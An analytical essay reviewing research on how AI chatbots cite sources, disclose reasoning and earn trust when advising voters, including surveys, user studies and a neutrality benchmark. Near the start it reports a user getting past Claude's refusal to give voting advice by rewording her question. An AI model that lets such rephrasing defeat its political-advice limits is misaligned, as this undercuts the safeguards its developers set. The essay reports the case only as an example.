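# What users need from source attribution and reasoning disclosure in AI advice systems

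## What can an AI adviser disclose, and how is trust in it measured?

People have begun to ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about candidates, ballot measures and public policy. Source attribution means telling users which documents or authorities an answer is based on, by name, link or quoted excerpt. Reasoning disclosure means showing how the system got from those sources to its answer. Both are intended to help people judge how far to follow advice they don't have time to check in full.

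The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a typical case. Mia Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot for the June 2026 primary, which had dozens of local contests, and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. Claude declined to answer. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, and Claude gave her links to voter guides and described each race. In the race for mayor, she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a while looked likely to take one of the two places in the general election. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced to the general election.

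A chatbot could tell a user like Taylor about its sources, its reasoning, its limits, and its instructions or purpose. Taylor got many sources. Because she had chosen what kind they would be, the links could show her where a description came from but not how a conservative or neutral guide would have described the same thing.

The reasoning matters more in this case than the links. With two places available, the advice to vote for Bass depends on an estimate of who was in danger of coming third. If Bass was safe, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out. A user who sees only "vote for Bass" and a list of voter guides can't tell whether that estimate was sound.

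A limit statement tells users what a system does not know or should not be used for. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, received while going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. In its answer on immigration, ChatGPT noted that one Senate candidate, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had less detailed material publicly available, and that it had therefore not assigned her generic Democratic positions. Without this notice, Johnson might have read a thin entry as a sign that she had no views.

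An AI adviser can also disclose its instructions. Taylor ran into Claude's when it first refused to answer her question, and got past them by rewording it. According to the Inquirer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their chatbots to avoid political answers that could expose biases. Johnson had also been refused before, without an explanation. In the later conversation, ChatGPT's reply included the rule that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. This comes close to intent disclosure, which means telling users what an AI has been instructed to achieve, but a model's account of its rules may differ from the actual rules. Identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, matters less to someone who opened the app on purpose. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies don't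 disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose which sources to draw on.

### How an answer gets its citations

A language model writes text from patterns it learned in training, and its training data stop at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A local primary will usually fall after that date, so the chatbot has to search. According to Google's documentation for developers who build on Gemini, the model reads the question and decides whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results and composes a response. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes much the same process for Claude. In recent versions of the tool, Claude can also write a small program that filters the results before they reach its context window, the text it can use while it writes.

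A citation is a record attached to a passage of the answer. In Anthropic's format, it contains the web page's address, its title and a quotation from it. Whether users get citations depends on the product as well as the model. For example, Anthropic lists web search without citations for its managed agents, a service for running Claude on longer tasks.

The record identifies a page that the model used, but omits the queries the model wrote and the pages it passed over. In elections, this selection tends to favor some candidates over others. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed, and some now publish material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such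 as bullet points. A citation can therefore link accurately to a page that a campaign wrote for chatbots to find. A link also doesn't guarantee claim-level support, meaning that the cited page supports the particular statement next to it.

An AI adviser can also disclose its reasoning. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, which is intermediate text where they break up the question, try out an approach and sometimes correct themselves. A company can display the trace, hide it, or show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened and rewritten version. A user can also ask "why Bass?" after seeing the answer and will get a post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the choice. It is an open question how faithful any of these texts is, meaning how far it reflects what led the model to its answer.

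### How many people ask, and what for

Few people use chatbots the way Taylor did. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of 5,273 US adults surveyed from 12 to 18 October 2026 were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The regional news site FingerLakes1.com breaks down what they wanted in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of those users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Some 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The breakdown is based on only 427 respondents and has a margin of error of 5.7 points.

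Other surveys give higher numbers, mostly because their questions were broader. In March 2026, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of 1,000 US adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so 44% had done so at some point. The most common purpose was fact-checking, at 24%. In the same survey, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that in May, 15% of 1,892 respondents, weighted to match registered voters, said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. But 62% expected to use Google Search, where an AI-written summary may appear above the results, so many more people could read AI answers about candidates than look for them.

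A growing share of people also use chatbots for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Internationally, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 10% used them for news every week, up from 7%. A third of those users had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was.

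*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examines what people type to AI models, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The study used 4.30 million conversations with ChatGPT and other commercial models, drawn from three public collections and dating from 2023 to 2025. Two language models labelled the users' messages. About 3.9% of conversations touched on politics. Of 248,935 political messages with a labelled purpose, 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, 11.8% asked the model to process a document, and 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued.

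Zu defines politics broadly, including courts, taxes, benefits and immigration forms. In the largest collection, elections and voting made up only 4.8% of political conversations. The collections are also not representative samples, because one consists of chats that users chose to share publicly and another comes from a site for comparing models. The labels for purpose matched those of human coders only about 64% of the time. I would not rely on the exact figures, but these problems can't account for a gap as wide as the one between 65% and 9%, so most people who discuss politics with a chatbot are looking for information.

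### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trust is a user's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it. People can use a system without fully trusting it. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in the Philadelphia Inquirer report, had Claude summarise each candidate, opened some of the links to check them, and filled in his ballot on the spot. His checking is evidence about reliance. Robert Siebelink, who chose among 61 candidates for governor of California with Claude's help, called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done," which is evidence about his trust but not about whether what he learned was correct.

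Overreliance means accepting wrong advice. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the reliability of the advice, so a high trust rating can be too high or too low depending on the adviser. The Reuters Institute finds that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Judging which group's trust is better calibrated would require a measure of how accurate that news is.

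Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, first without citations and then with them.

| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 65 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 10 | 20 |
| All answers accepted | 75 | 88 |
| Cases judged correctly | 85 | 78 |

A user judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Without citations, the user accepts 65 right answers and rejects 20 wrong ones, making 85 correct judgments. With citations, the user accepts 68 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, making 78. The user accepts 3 more right answers but also 10 more wrong ones, so acceptance rises by 13 while correct judgments fall by 7. Researchers who report only acceptance will count this harm as a success. Overreliance rises from one third of the wrong answers to two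 thirds.

Someone who accepted all of the adviser's answers would be correct in 70 cases, so the user's own judgment added 15 correct cases before the citations and 8 after. If the adviser were right 95 times in 100, a readiness to accept its answers would be sensible.

The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about whether citations have this effect. But it is plausible that an adviser would be wrong this often. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May on a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This figure is not directly comparable to the example's 30 in 100, because an answer with an error can still give sound advice.

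### Questions without an answer key

This scoring requires someone to know which 70 answers are right. That is easy for "who is the incumbent mayor?" and hard for "who is likelier to keep Pratt out?", though the second is still a factual question that polls and results bear on. "Should I prefer Bass to Raman?" is a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree because their values differ, their reading of the evidence differs, or both. Two voters can agree on every fact about both candidates and still rank them differently. A researcher who marked "vote for Bass" as the right answer would be scoring people by the researcher's own politics. Taylor can be right to accept a recommendation that her neighbour is right to reject, and in that case overreliance, as defined above, cannot be measured.

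Part of such a question can become factual again if the user supplies the values. Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election* (2026) gives a prompt for the same California primary. In it, the writer describes himself as a centrist liberal wary of government overreach and names his favourite political writers, then asks for each candidate's policies, endorsements and main differences, along with advice. An AI adviser can be wrong about whether a candidate's record fits that description. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta voter interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer, asked ChatGPT which candidate for governor was the most libertarian and told it to go by voting history. Someone could check the answer against the votes, but would first have to decide which votes count as libertarian.

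So researchers have to measure other things. They can measure what users learn by testing them on checkable statements before and after they use the chatbot, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the research behind *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. These tests can be scored against correct answers, but they cover only facts. They also guard against a danger that Batista described to NPR, that users leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". But they can miss one-sided selection of facts, since a person can learn ten true things that all favour one candidate.

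Perceived fairness is a more direct measure of selection. Researchers ask users whether an answer treated the competing positions evenly. The rating means little if it comes only from people who agree with the answer. That is a real risk if AI tends to mirror its users' biases, as David Rand of Cornell University told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Showing the same answer to supporters of both sides is more informative. Even then, an answer that both sides find fair may have left out something important.

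The remaining measure is the fit between a person's choice and their own values. Voting advice applications already calculate something similar by comparing a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates. Rand tried an informal version before a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum, asked an AI which candidates best matched his values, and checked the picks with friends who knew local politics better; they endorsed his reasoning. In a study, researchers would need to record the voter's values separately and take the candidates' positions from documents. They would also have to decide how much weight to give each issue and how to treat a candidate with hardly any published positions. If the voter's priorities shift during the conversation, the measured fit will depend on whether researchers use the values stated before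 or after it.

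## What do users say they want to be told?

Mia Taylor asked Claude for links on her own initiative. To find out how common such wishes are, researchers have either asked people to rate a list of possible disclosures or asked them to describe in their own words what they want from AI. People ask for a lot more when they are given a list.

### Rating a list of features

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people living in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026. Respondents were 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI models or put them into products) and 56 policymakers, including advisers on AI policy. Of the 400, 36% lived in the United States and 32% in South Africa.

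Each respondent rated the importance of 13 features from 1 to 5. Six are things a user might see while using a chatbot: a label saying that AI wrote the text, a plain-language explanation, a confidence indicator (a label, percentage or phrase showing how sure the system is), usage limits, source citations, and the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. The other seven concern the company and how it built the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and a way to challenge an answer. Respondents also said whether an AI tool they used offered each feature.

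To calculate the gap score, the researchers converted the average importance rating to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available, leaving out those who didn't know. For example, a feature with an average rating of 4.2 has an importance of (4.2 − 1) ÷ 4 × 100 = 80. If 45% of people say their tool offers it, the gap is 80 − 45 = 35 points.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
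|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the builders' average gap at 17, which doesn't change the order of the groups.)

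The three groups care about these features almost equally but differ in what they think they are getting. Some builders may use developer tools that show more, but anyone can read a privacy policy, and 80% of builders said they had privacy information, compared with 66% of end-users. So end-users probably report having less partly because they haven't found or can't understand some of the features that exist.

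Smith and colleagues think the pattern reflects power, because builders have more say over which features companies create and in what form. The survey results fit this explanation but can't establish it, since the survey didn't measure anyone's influence. Recruitment also complicates the comparison. The researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and 110 through their own professional networks. The main text says most builders came from Prolific, while the appendix says most came from the networks. If the appendix is right, many of the builders may already have been interested in transparency and known where to look for it. The end-users came mainly from Prolific, so this matters less for their figures.

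A bigger weakness is that nearly everything on the list scored as important. The averages ran from 3.97 to 4.75, or about 74 to 94 on the 100-point scale. Respondents give up nothing by rating one more feature important. Among end-users, the gap was 55 points for confidence indicators and 20 for usage limits, a difference of 35. Importance can account for at most 20 of those points, so availability must account for at least 15. A large gap is therefore a better guide to what users haven't seen than to what they want most.

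Leaving out the "don't know" answers also makes some gaps look smaller than they are. For example, 121 of the 400 respondents didn't know whether their tool had independent audits. An audit that users don't know about can't help them judge an answer, so there is a good case for counting these respondents as not having one.

### Choosing only three

Respondents' priorities were clearer when they could pick only a few features. For a low-stakes scenario in which a chatbot answers a question about the location of the Magnetic North Pole, they chose the three disclosures they would find most useful. Among end-users, 72% chose sources, compared with 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders. Across the whole sample, 74% chose an explanation, 64% sources and 48% a confidence indicator. Only 18% chose privacy information, although all three groups had rated it among the most important features.

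Users' stated interest in seeing system prompts depends heavily on how the question is asked. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 users about system prompts alone, and 89% wanted some transparency about them. About 27% wanted to see the full prompt and 23% preferred a summary. They worried most that a prompt could build a biased worldview into the answers, an obvious concern for political advice. But when respondents in the North Pole scenario chose their top three from the system prompt and 12 other features, only 17% included the system prompt.

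End-users then saw a second scenario, in which a chatbot lists possible causes of a headache that has lasted four hours. The share who chose usage limits rose from 12% to 44%, while the share who chose sources stayed about the same, at 74%. Smith and colleagues also held a focus group with end-users from the survey. In one scenario, a chatbot suggested stress or indigestion to a woman with chest pain who was having a heart attack. Here too, participants wanted the system to make clear what it should not be used for.

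Higher stakes are probably part of the reason for the rise, but the wording also changed. In the North Pole scenario, the limit statement said the system was only for "educational study support", which is of little use to someone asking where the pole is. The headache version warned against using the system for diagnosis and told the user to consult a medical professional. Some people may have chosen it simply because it was a better statement.

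Neither scenario is political, and I doubt that the health result applies directly to voting. A person with a headache can see a doctor, who knows more than the chatbot, but no professional can tell Taylor whether she should prefer Bass to Raman. A useful limit statement about a voting choice would have to do something other than refer the user to an expert. For example, ChatGPT told Adam Johnson that one candidate had published little about immigration. In the scenario closest to politics, policymakers asked a chatbot about current standards for AI transparency. Of the 56 people who answered, 73% chose sources and 18% chose usage limits. But that is a small sample, and the question was a factual one about existing rules.

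### Documents written for experts

AI companies already publish much of what the survey lists, mostly in model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's training, test results and limitations, and a system card does much the same for a whole AI system. Fewer than a third of end-users knew of either. Those who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 among builders. That is a decent score, so the main obstacle seems to be that few people know about the cards. But the end-users who know of system cards are probably more technical than the rest, and a wider audience might find them less useful.

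A card also doesn't cover what a voter usually wants to know. Taylor might learn from it how the developer tested Claude for political bias, but she can't learn why Claude thought Bass was the safer vote.

Expert documents can still help users indirectly if someone they trust reads them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot version of a voting advice application, which researchers tried out with 331 people in Germany in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Of the ten participants they interviewed, one wanted an outside company to check the chatbot and certify that it was neutral, and another wanted to know about the vested interests of the people behind it. Smith and colleagues recommend keeping the documentation and also putting the same information into forms that ordinary users can follow.

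### What people ask for in their own words

In the German interviews, nine of the ten participants said they wanted references in the chatbot's answers so they could check what it told them. One pointed out that people who don't trust the bot could then read the original. This is the most direct evidence that people want sources for political advice, but it comes from only ten people, and the interviewers had asked them about trust.

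People mention sources less often when they can ask for anything. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, asked 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle what information they would want from a civic AI tool. The most common request was for information about local issues (23 people), followed by accurate or well-sourced information (15) and what the council had decided and done (14). Ten people raised concerns about AI or set conditions for using it, and one of them asked for language that was not "politically twisted". All 72 had recently used a tool that linked every statement in its summaries to a recorded public comment. This may have made them think of sources, or satisfied them so well that they saw no need to ask for them. The sample was also 61% Democratic and 4% Republican, so it provides little evidence about what conservatives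 want.

A much larger study found the same worry about accuracy. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%. This category included fake citations and the effort of checking answers, which one American called a "fact-check tax". The interviews didn't ask about disclosure, the respondents were all active Claude users, and Claude also sorted their answers into categories. But the complaint about checking is still a useful warning for citation designers, since a link that users have to verify adds to their work.

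*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what people want from AI in general. It analyses 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI how to behave and to write two to five sentences. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value.

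Many also asked the AI to say when it was unsure. One wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up". Eighteen percent objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence their opinions, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The exact percentages depend on the coder's judgment. When a second person coded a sample, agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

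### Authoritative sources or all sides

Most people who asked for truthfulness just wanted facts or accuracy. Those who went into more detail disagreed about how an AI should arrive at the truth. Some wanted it to rely on authority, using only reliable sources and preferably the consensus of experts. Others wanted it to present information from all sides so they could form their own opinions. Smaller groups included people who trusted peer review and people who wanted to hear unpopular views without "censorship".

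An adviser can't always satisfy both wishes with the same citations. Suppose a city votes on rent control. A user who trusts authority might want the official cost estimate and a survey of economists. A user who wants all sides would also expect to hear from tenants' groups and landlords, and might see a list of official sources as one side's case. The first user could object that the longer list gives lobbyists the same standing as researchers.

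As a compromise, some respondents suggested presenting several viewpoints only where there is no consensus. This works well for settled facts such as the date of an election, but on a contested question someone has to decide whether a consensus exists, which is often part of the dispute. The study doesn't report how many respondents held each view. The closest figure it gives is the 10% who asked for different sources, multiple viewpoints or respect for all cultures.

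Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that developers lose these differences when they train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, because a choice records which answer a person preferred but not why. Two people may pick the same well-cited answer, one because its sources are official and the other because its sources disagree with each other.

### Do people ask to see the reasoning?

Explanations were popular in the North Pole scenario, but this is not clear evidence that people want to see how a model reasons. The sample explanation was only two sentences long. It said that the system had compared several sources and picked the one with the strongest scientific consensus, then warned that its data might be out of date. This is closer to a post-hoc explanation with a limit statement attached than to a reasoning trace, and some respondents may have chosen it for the warning.

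In studies of longer reasoning displays, users agree less about what they want to see. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested Hippo, a tool that shows a model's reasoning as a tree and lets users change it. One participant said that "seeing the reasoning is so important", while others didn't think they needed to see the steps.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, studied people who asked a chatbot for help with habits and difficult feelings. Participants found the chatbot less warm and engaging when it showed no "thinking" before its reply. But this thinking was a short statement of good intentions or expertise, so the result concerns the chatbot's manner more than its reasoning. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Cox and colleagues cite, users were more satisfied with references than with step-by-step reasoning or no explanation.

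So people seem to want sources more than reasoning, though none of this evidence about reasoning concerns politics. What people want also may not be what would help them. Taylor wanted links, but she couldn't tell from them whether the advice to vote for Bass was sound.

### What people say and what they do

Open questions avoid the problem of a list on which everything looks important, but people answering them write down what comes to mind and leave out what they take for granted. Only 2% of the PRISM respondents asked for privacy, whereas the people in Smith and colleagues' survey put it among their top concerns when they saw it on a list. Many more users may care about privacy than the 2% who mentioned it, but the survey doesn't show that they would choose it over a citation.

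Neither method shows what people will do with a disclosure. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with language models. Only 12 of the responses they examined contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. These are only a few cases, and the users may have liked the worse answers for other reasons, such as style, but people can sincerely want the truth and still be unable to recognise it when they get it.

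The German voters knew that chatbots make mistakes, and several said they would never rely on one alone. Yet few questioned what this chatbot told them. One interviewee, who had a negative view of AI, took its recommendations at face value until reminded that they might be inaccurate. This person then noticed for the first time that the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed.

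## What do people want from an answer to a contested political question?

A chatbot can win approval by echoing its users, as one of the German voters eventually noticed, but it is harder to please people who disagree with each other. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supporters and opponents of a policy could approve of the same answer.

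Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 contested issues in US politics, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The researchers took ten questions on each issue from Reddit, some neutral and some strongly for or against the policy, and collected eight answers to each question. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each wrote a default answer, with no instructions beyond length and formatting. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for the policy, an argument against it, and a balanced answer that gave both arguments equal space and ended with the trade-offs, without taking a side. The answers were about 150 words long.

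The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue. They didn't know which model had written the answer or what instructions it had received. They gave each answer seven ratings, for a total of 208,152. The researchers grouped participants by their position on the issue, not by party, so that they didn't have to treat every issue as a contest between liberals and conservatives. Most participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

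The main measure was agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is "agree". A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average reply was close to "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues call an answer neutral if it achieves maximum equal approval. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval scores from the two sides. The first step is to discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

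y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x)

The researchers apply this rule to each issue separately, but their averages over all 20 issues show how it works:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier of these averages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
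| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

Grok's default answers have as small a gap as the balanced ones, but the first step eliminates them because both sides prefer the balanced answers. Without that step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. Grok's gap is also small partly because its answers did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation, and these differences cancel out when averaged.

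The balanced answer achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, GPT's and Gemini's default answers on three each, and Claude's on two. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

People approve of a balanced answer somewhat less than they approve of an argument for their own side. Conservatives rated the conservative argument 0.74 and the balanced answer 0.68, while liberals rated the liberal argument 0.75 and the balanced answer 0.69. Both drops are under 10%, but some issues produced larger ones. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2% on average, so people could see that an answer was fair and still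 wish it had agreed with them.

A chatbot company would probably care more about the comparison with GPT's default answers. Switching from those to balanced answers raised approval among conservatives from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered it among liberals from 0.72 to 0.69.

### Which side likes the default answers?

Liberals liked the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama better than conservatives did. The two sides rated the balanced answers almost equally, so the gap isn't due to liberals approving of AI more in general. But on school vouchers and the protection of hate speech, conservatives liked most of the default answers better than liberals did. Developers also test their models for neutrality, but according to Stray and colleagues, they check only for a liberal or conservative slant and don't ask people to rate the answers.

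The result may not apply outside the United States. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared about 148,000 AI-written texts with the positions of Sweden's parties before the 2026 election. Five of the six models usually took positions near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. It measured the texts' political positions rather than readers' approval, so the two studies could both be right, even about the same model.

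### Reasons for liking or disliking an answer

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and a language model sorted the explanations by reason. Stray and colleagues looked at answers that people clearly liked, with an average rating of at least 0.75 (37% of all cases), and answers they clearly disliked, with an average of 0.25 or below (8%).

| Reason | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
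|---|---|---|---|
| **Among liked answers** | | | |
| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Balanced presentation | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Agrees with the user | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Supported by evidence | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| **Among disliked answers** | | | |
| One-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Lacks evidence or citations | 10% | 11% | 12% |
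| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Unreliable or biased sources | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Evidence and sources were among the reasons, but far behind clarity and tone. The study can't show what citations would have added, because it didn't compare answers with and without them. None of its prompts asked for sources, and the sample answer in the paper, on birthright citizenship, has none. The study does show that a short political answer can win fairly broad approval without citations.

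Users rarely ask for sources. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, had US adults discuss topics such as immigration, vaccines and highway repairs with ChatGPT in November 2024. Only 54 (7%) of the 747 people whose conversations they analysed asked for references. Yet most people in the survey by Smith and colleagues wanted references. An adviser that gives sources only on request will leave most of that demand unmet. The model in the ChatGPT study, GPT-4o, did add more links on controversial topics.

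People complained of one-sidedness in 45% of the balanced answers they disliked, even though both sides had equal space. Some of this may be labelling error. The pattern also fits what psychologists call the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. These complaints were rare overall, because people clearly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they rated.

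### Whose sources should count?

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on chatbot design with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In a deliberative poll, a representative group answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the poll, reports widespread agreement that chatbots should cite sources.

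Participants agreed less about which ones. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports support for four proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers also surveyed a control group twice, without deliberation, to see how much opinions would have changed anyway.

| Chatbots should... | US before | US after | US change minus control group's | In favour after, US | In favour after, Germany |
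|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cite local media and national guidance, even against the chatbot maker's values | 6.73 | 6.94 | −0.03 | 64% | 71% |
| cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 6.41 | 6.76 | +0.55 | 65% | 84% |
| draw mainly on global authorities such as the World Health Organization | 6.36 | 6.64 | +0.21 | 65% | 84% |
| draw mainly on the user's national organizations | 5.92 | 6.35 | +0.39 | 59% | 51% |

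In the United States, only the rise for peer-reviewed science and major press outlets was clearly larger than the change in the control group. In Germany, national organizations had the only clear gain but were still the least popular at the end.

All four proposals had majority support in both countries, even though they conflict. A chatbot can't draw mainly on global authorities and also mainly on national ones, yet 65% of Americans favoured the former and 59% the latter, so at least 24% must have favoured both. The ratings show which sources people find acceptable, but not which they would choose when the World Health Organization and their own health ministry disagree.

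Related proposals dealt with whose perspectives a chatbot should present. Only 39% of Americans wanted it to use their national organizations' perspectives regardless of those organizations' human rights records, but 62% supported using them with an exception for views that violate human rights or marginalise some groups. Someone has to decide which views the exception covers, and on issues such as abortion or transgender athletes, the two sides disagree about whose rights are at stake.

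Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, put the same proposals, and others on chatbots, taxes, climate and voting, to 4,088 Americans. Participants rated a set of proposals, discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and rated the proposals again. A control group talked to the AI about travel instead. On the 34 proposals from the Meta poll, individual ratings changed by an average of 1.30 points in either direction. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the original deliberation, which did not happen in the control group.

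That result covers the whole set of proposals, so it doesn't show how the chats changed support for each kind of source. A company may also have a conflict of interest when its chatbot advises people on which sources chatbots should use. Hewitt and colleagues say that shifts that benefit the model's maker would be especially concerning.

Even a popular rule like "cite local media" can fail in practice, because some partisan sites look like local news outlets. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots. About 48% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

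Two chatbots can also draw on very different material to answer the same voter. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which researchers made Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. The test doesn't show that the sources caused the picks, and OpenAI objected that the test's developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

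### Approval, accuracy and being informed

PARETO measures approval, and its participants were not checking facts. Suppose an answer puts the cost of a ballot measure at $100 per household when the official estimate is $300. If neither side knows the estimate, the answer could receive maximum equal approval despite the error. The researchers also did not test whether anyone had learned anything.

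These measures should be kept apart. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users rated flattering chatbots as more trustworthy than others. People's approval of a model is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. In DeliberationBench, people rated GPT-5 lower than most of the other models for qualities such as accuracy and enjoyment, yet the six models changed opinions to a similar extent. Xue and colleagues found that people liked ChatGPT less when its language was more complex, but ended up with more favourable attitudes on issues such as immigration and vaccines. This is a correlation, so something else about those conversations may explain it.

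### Balance, false balance and taking sides

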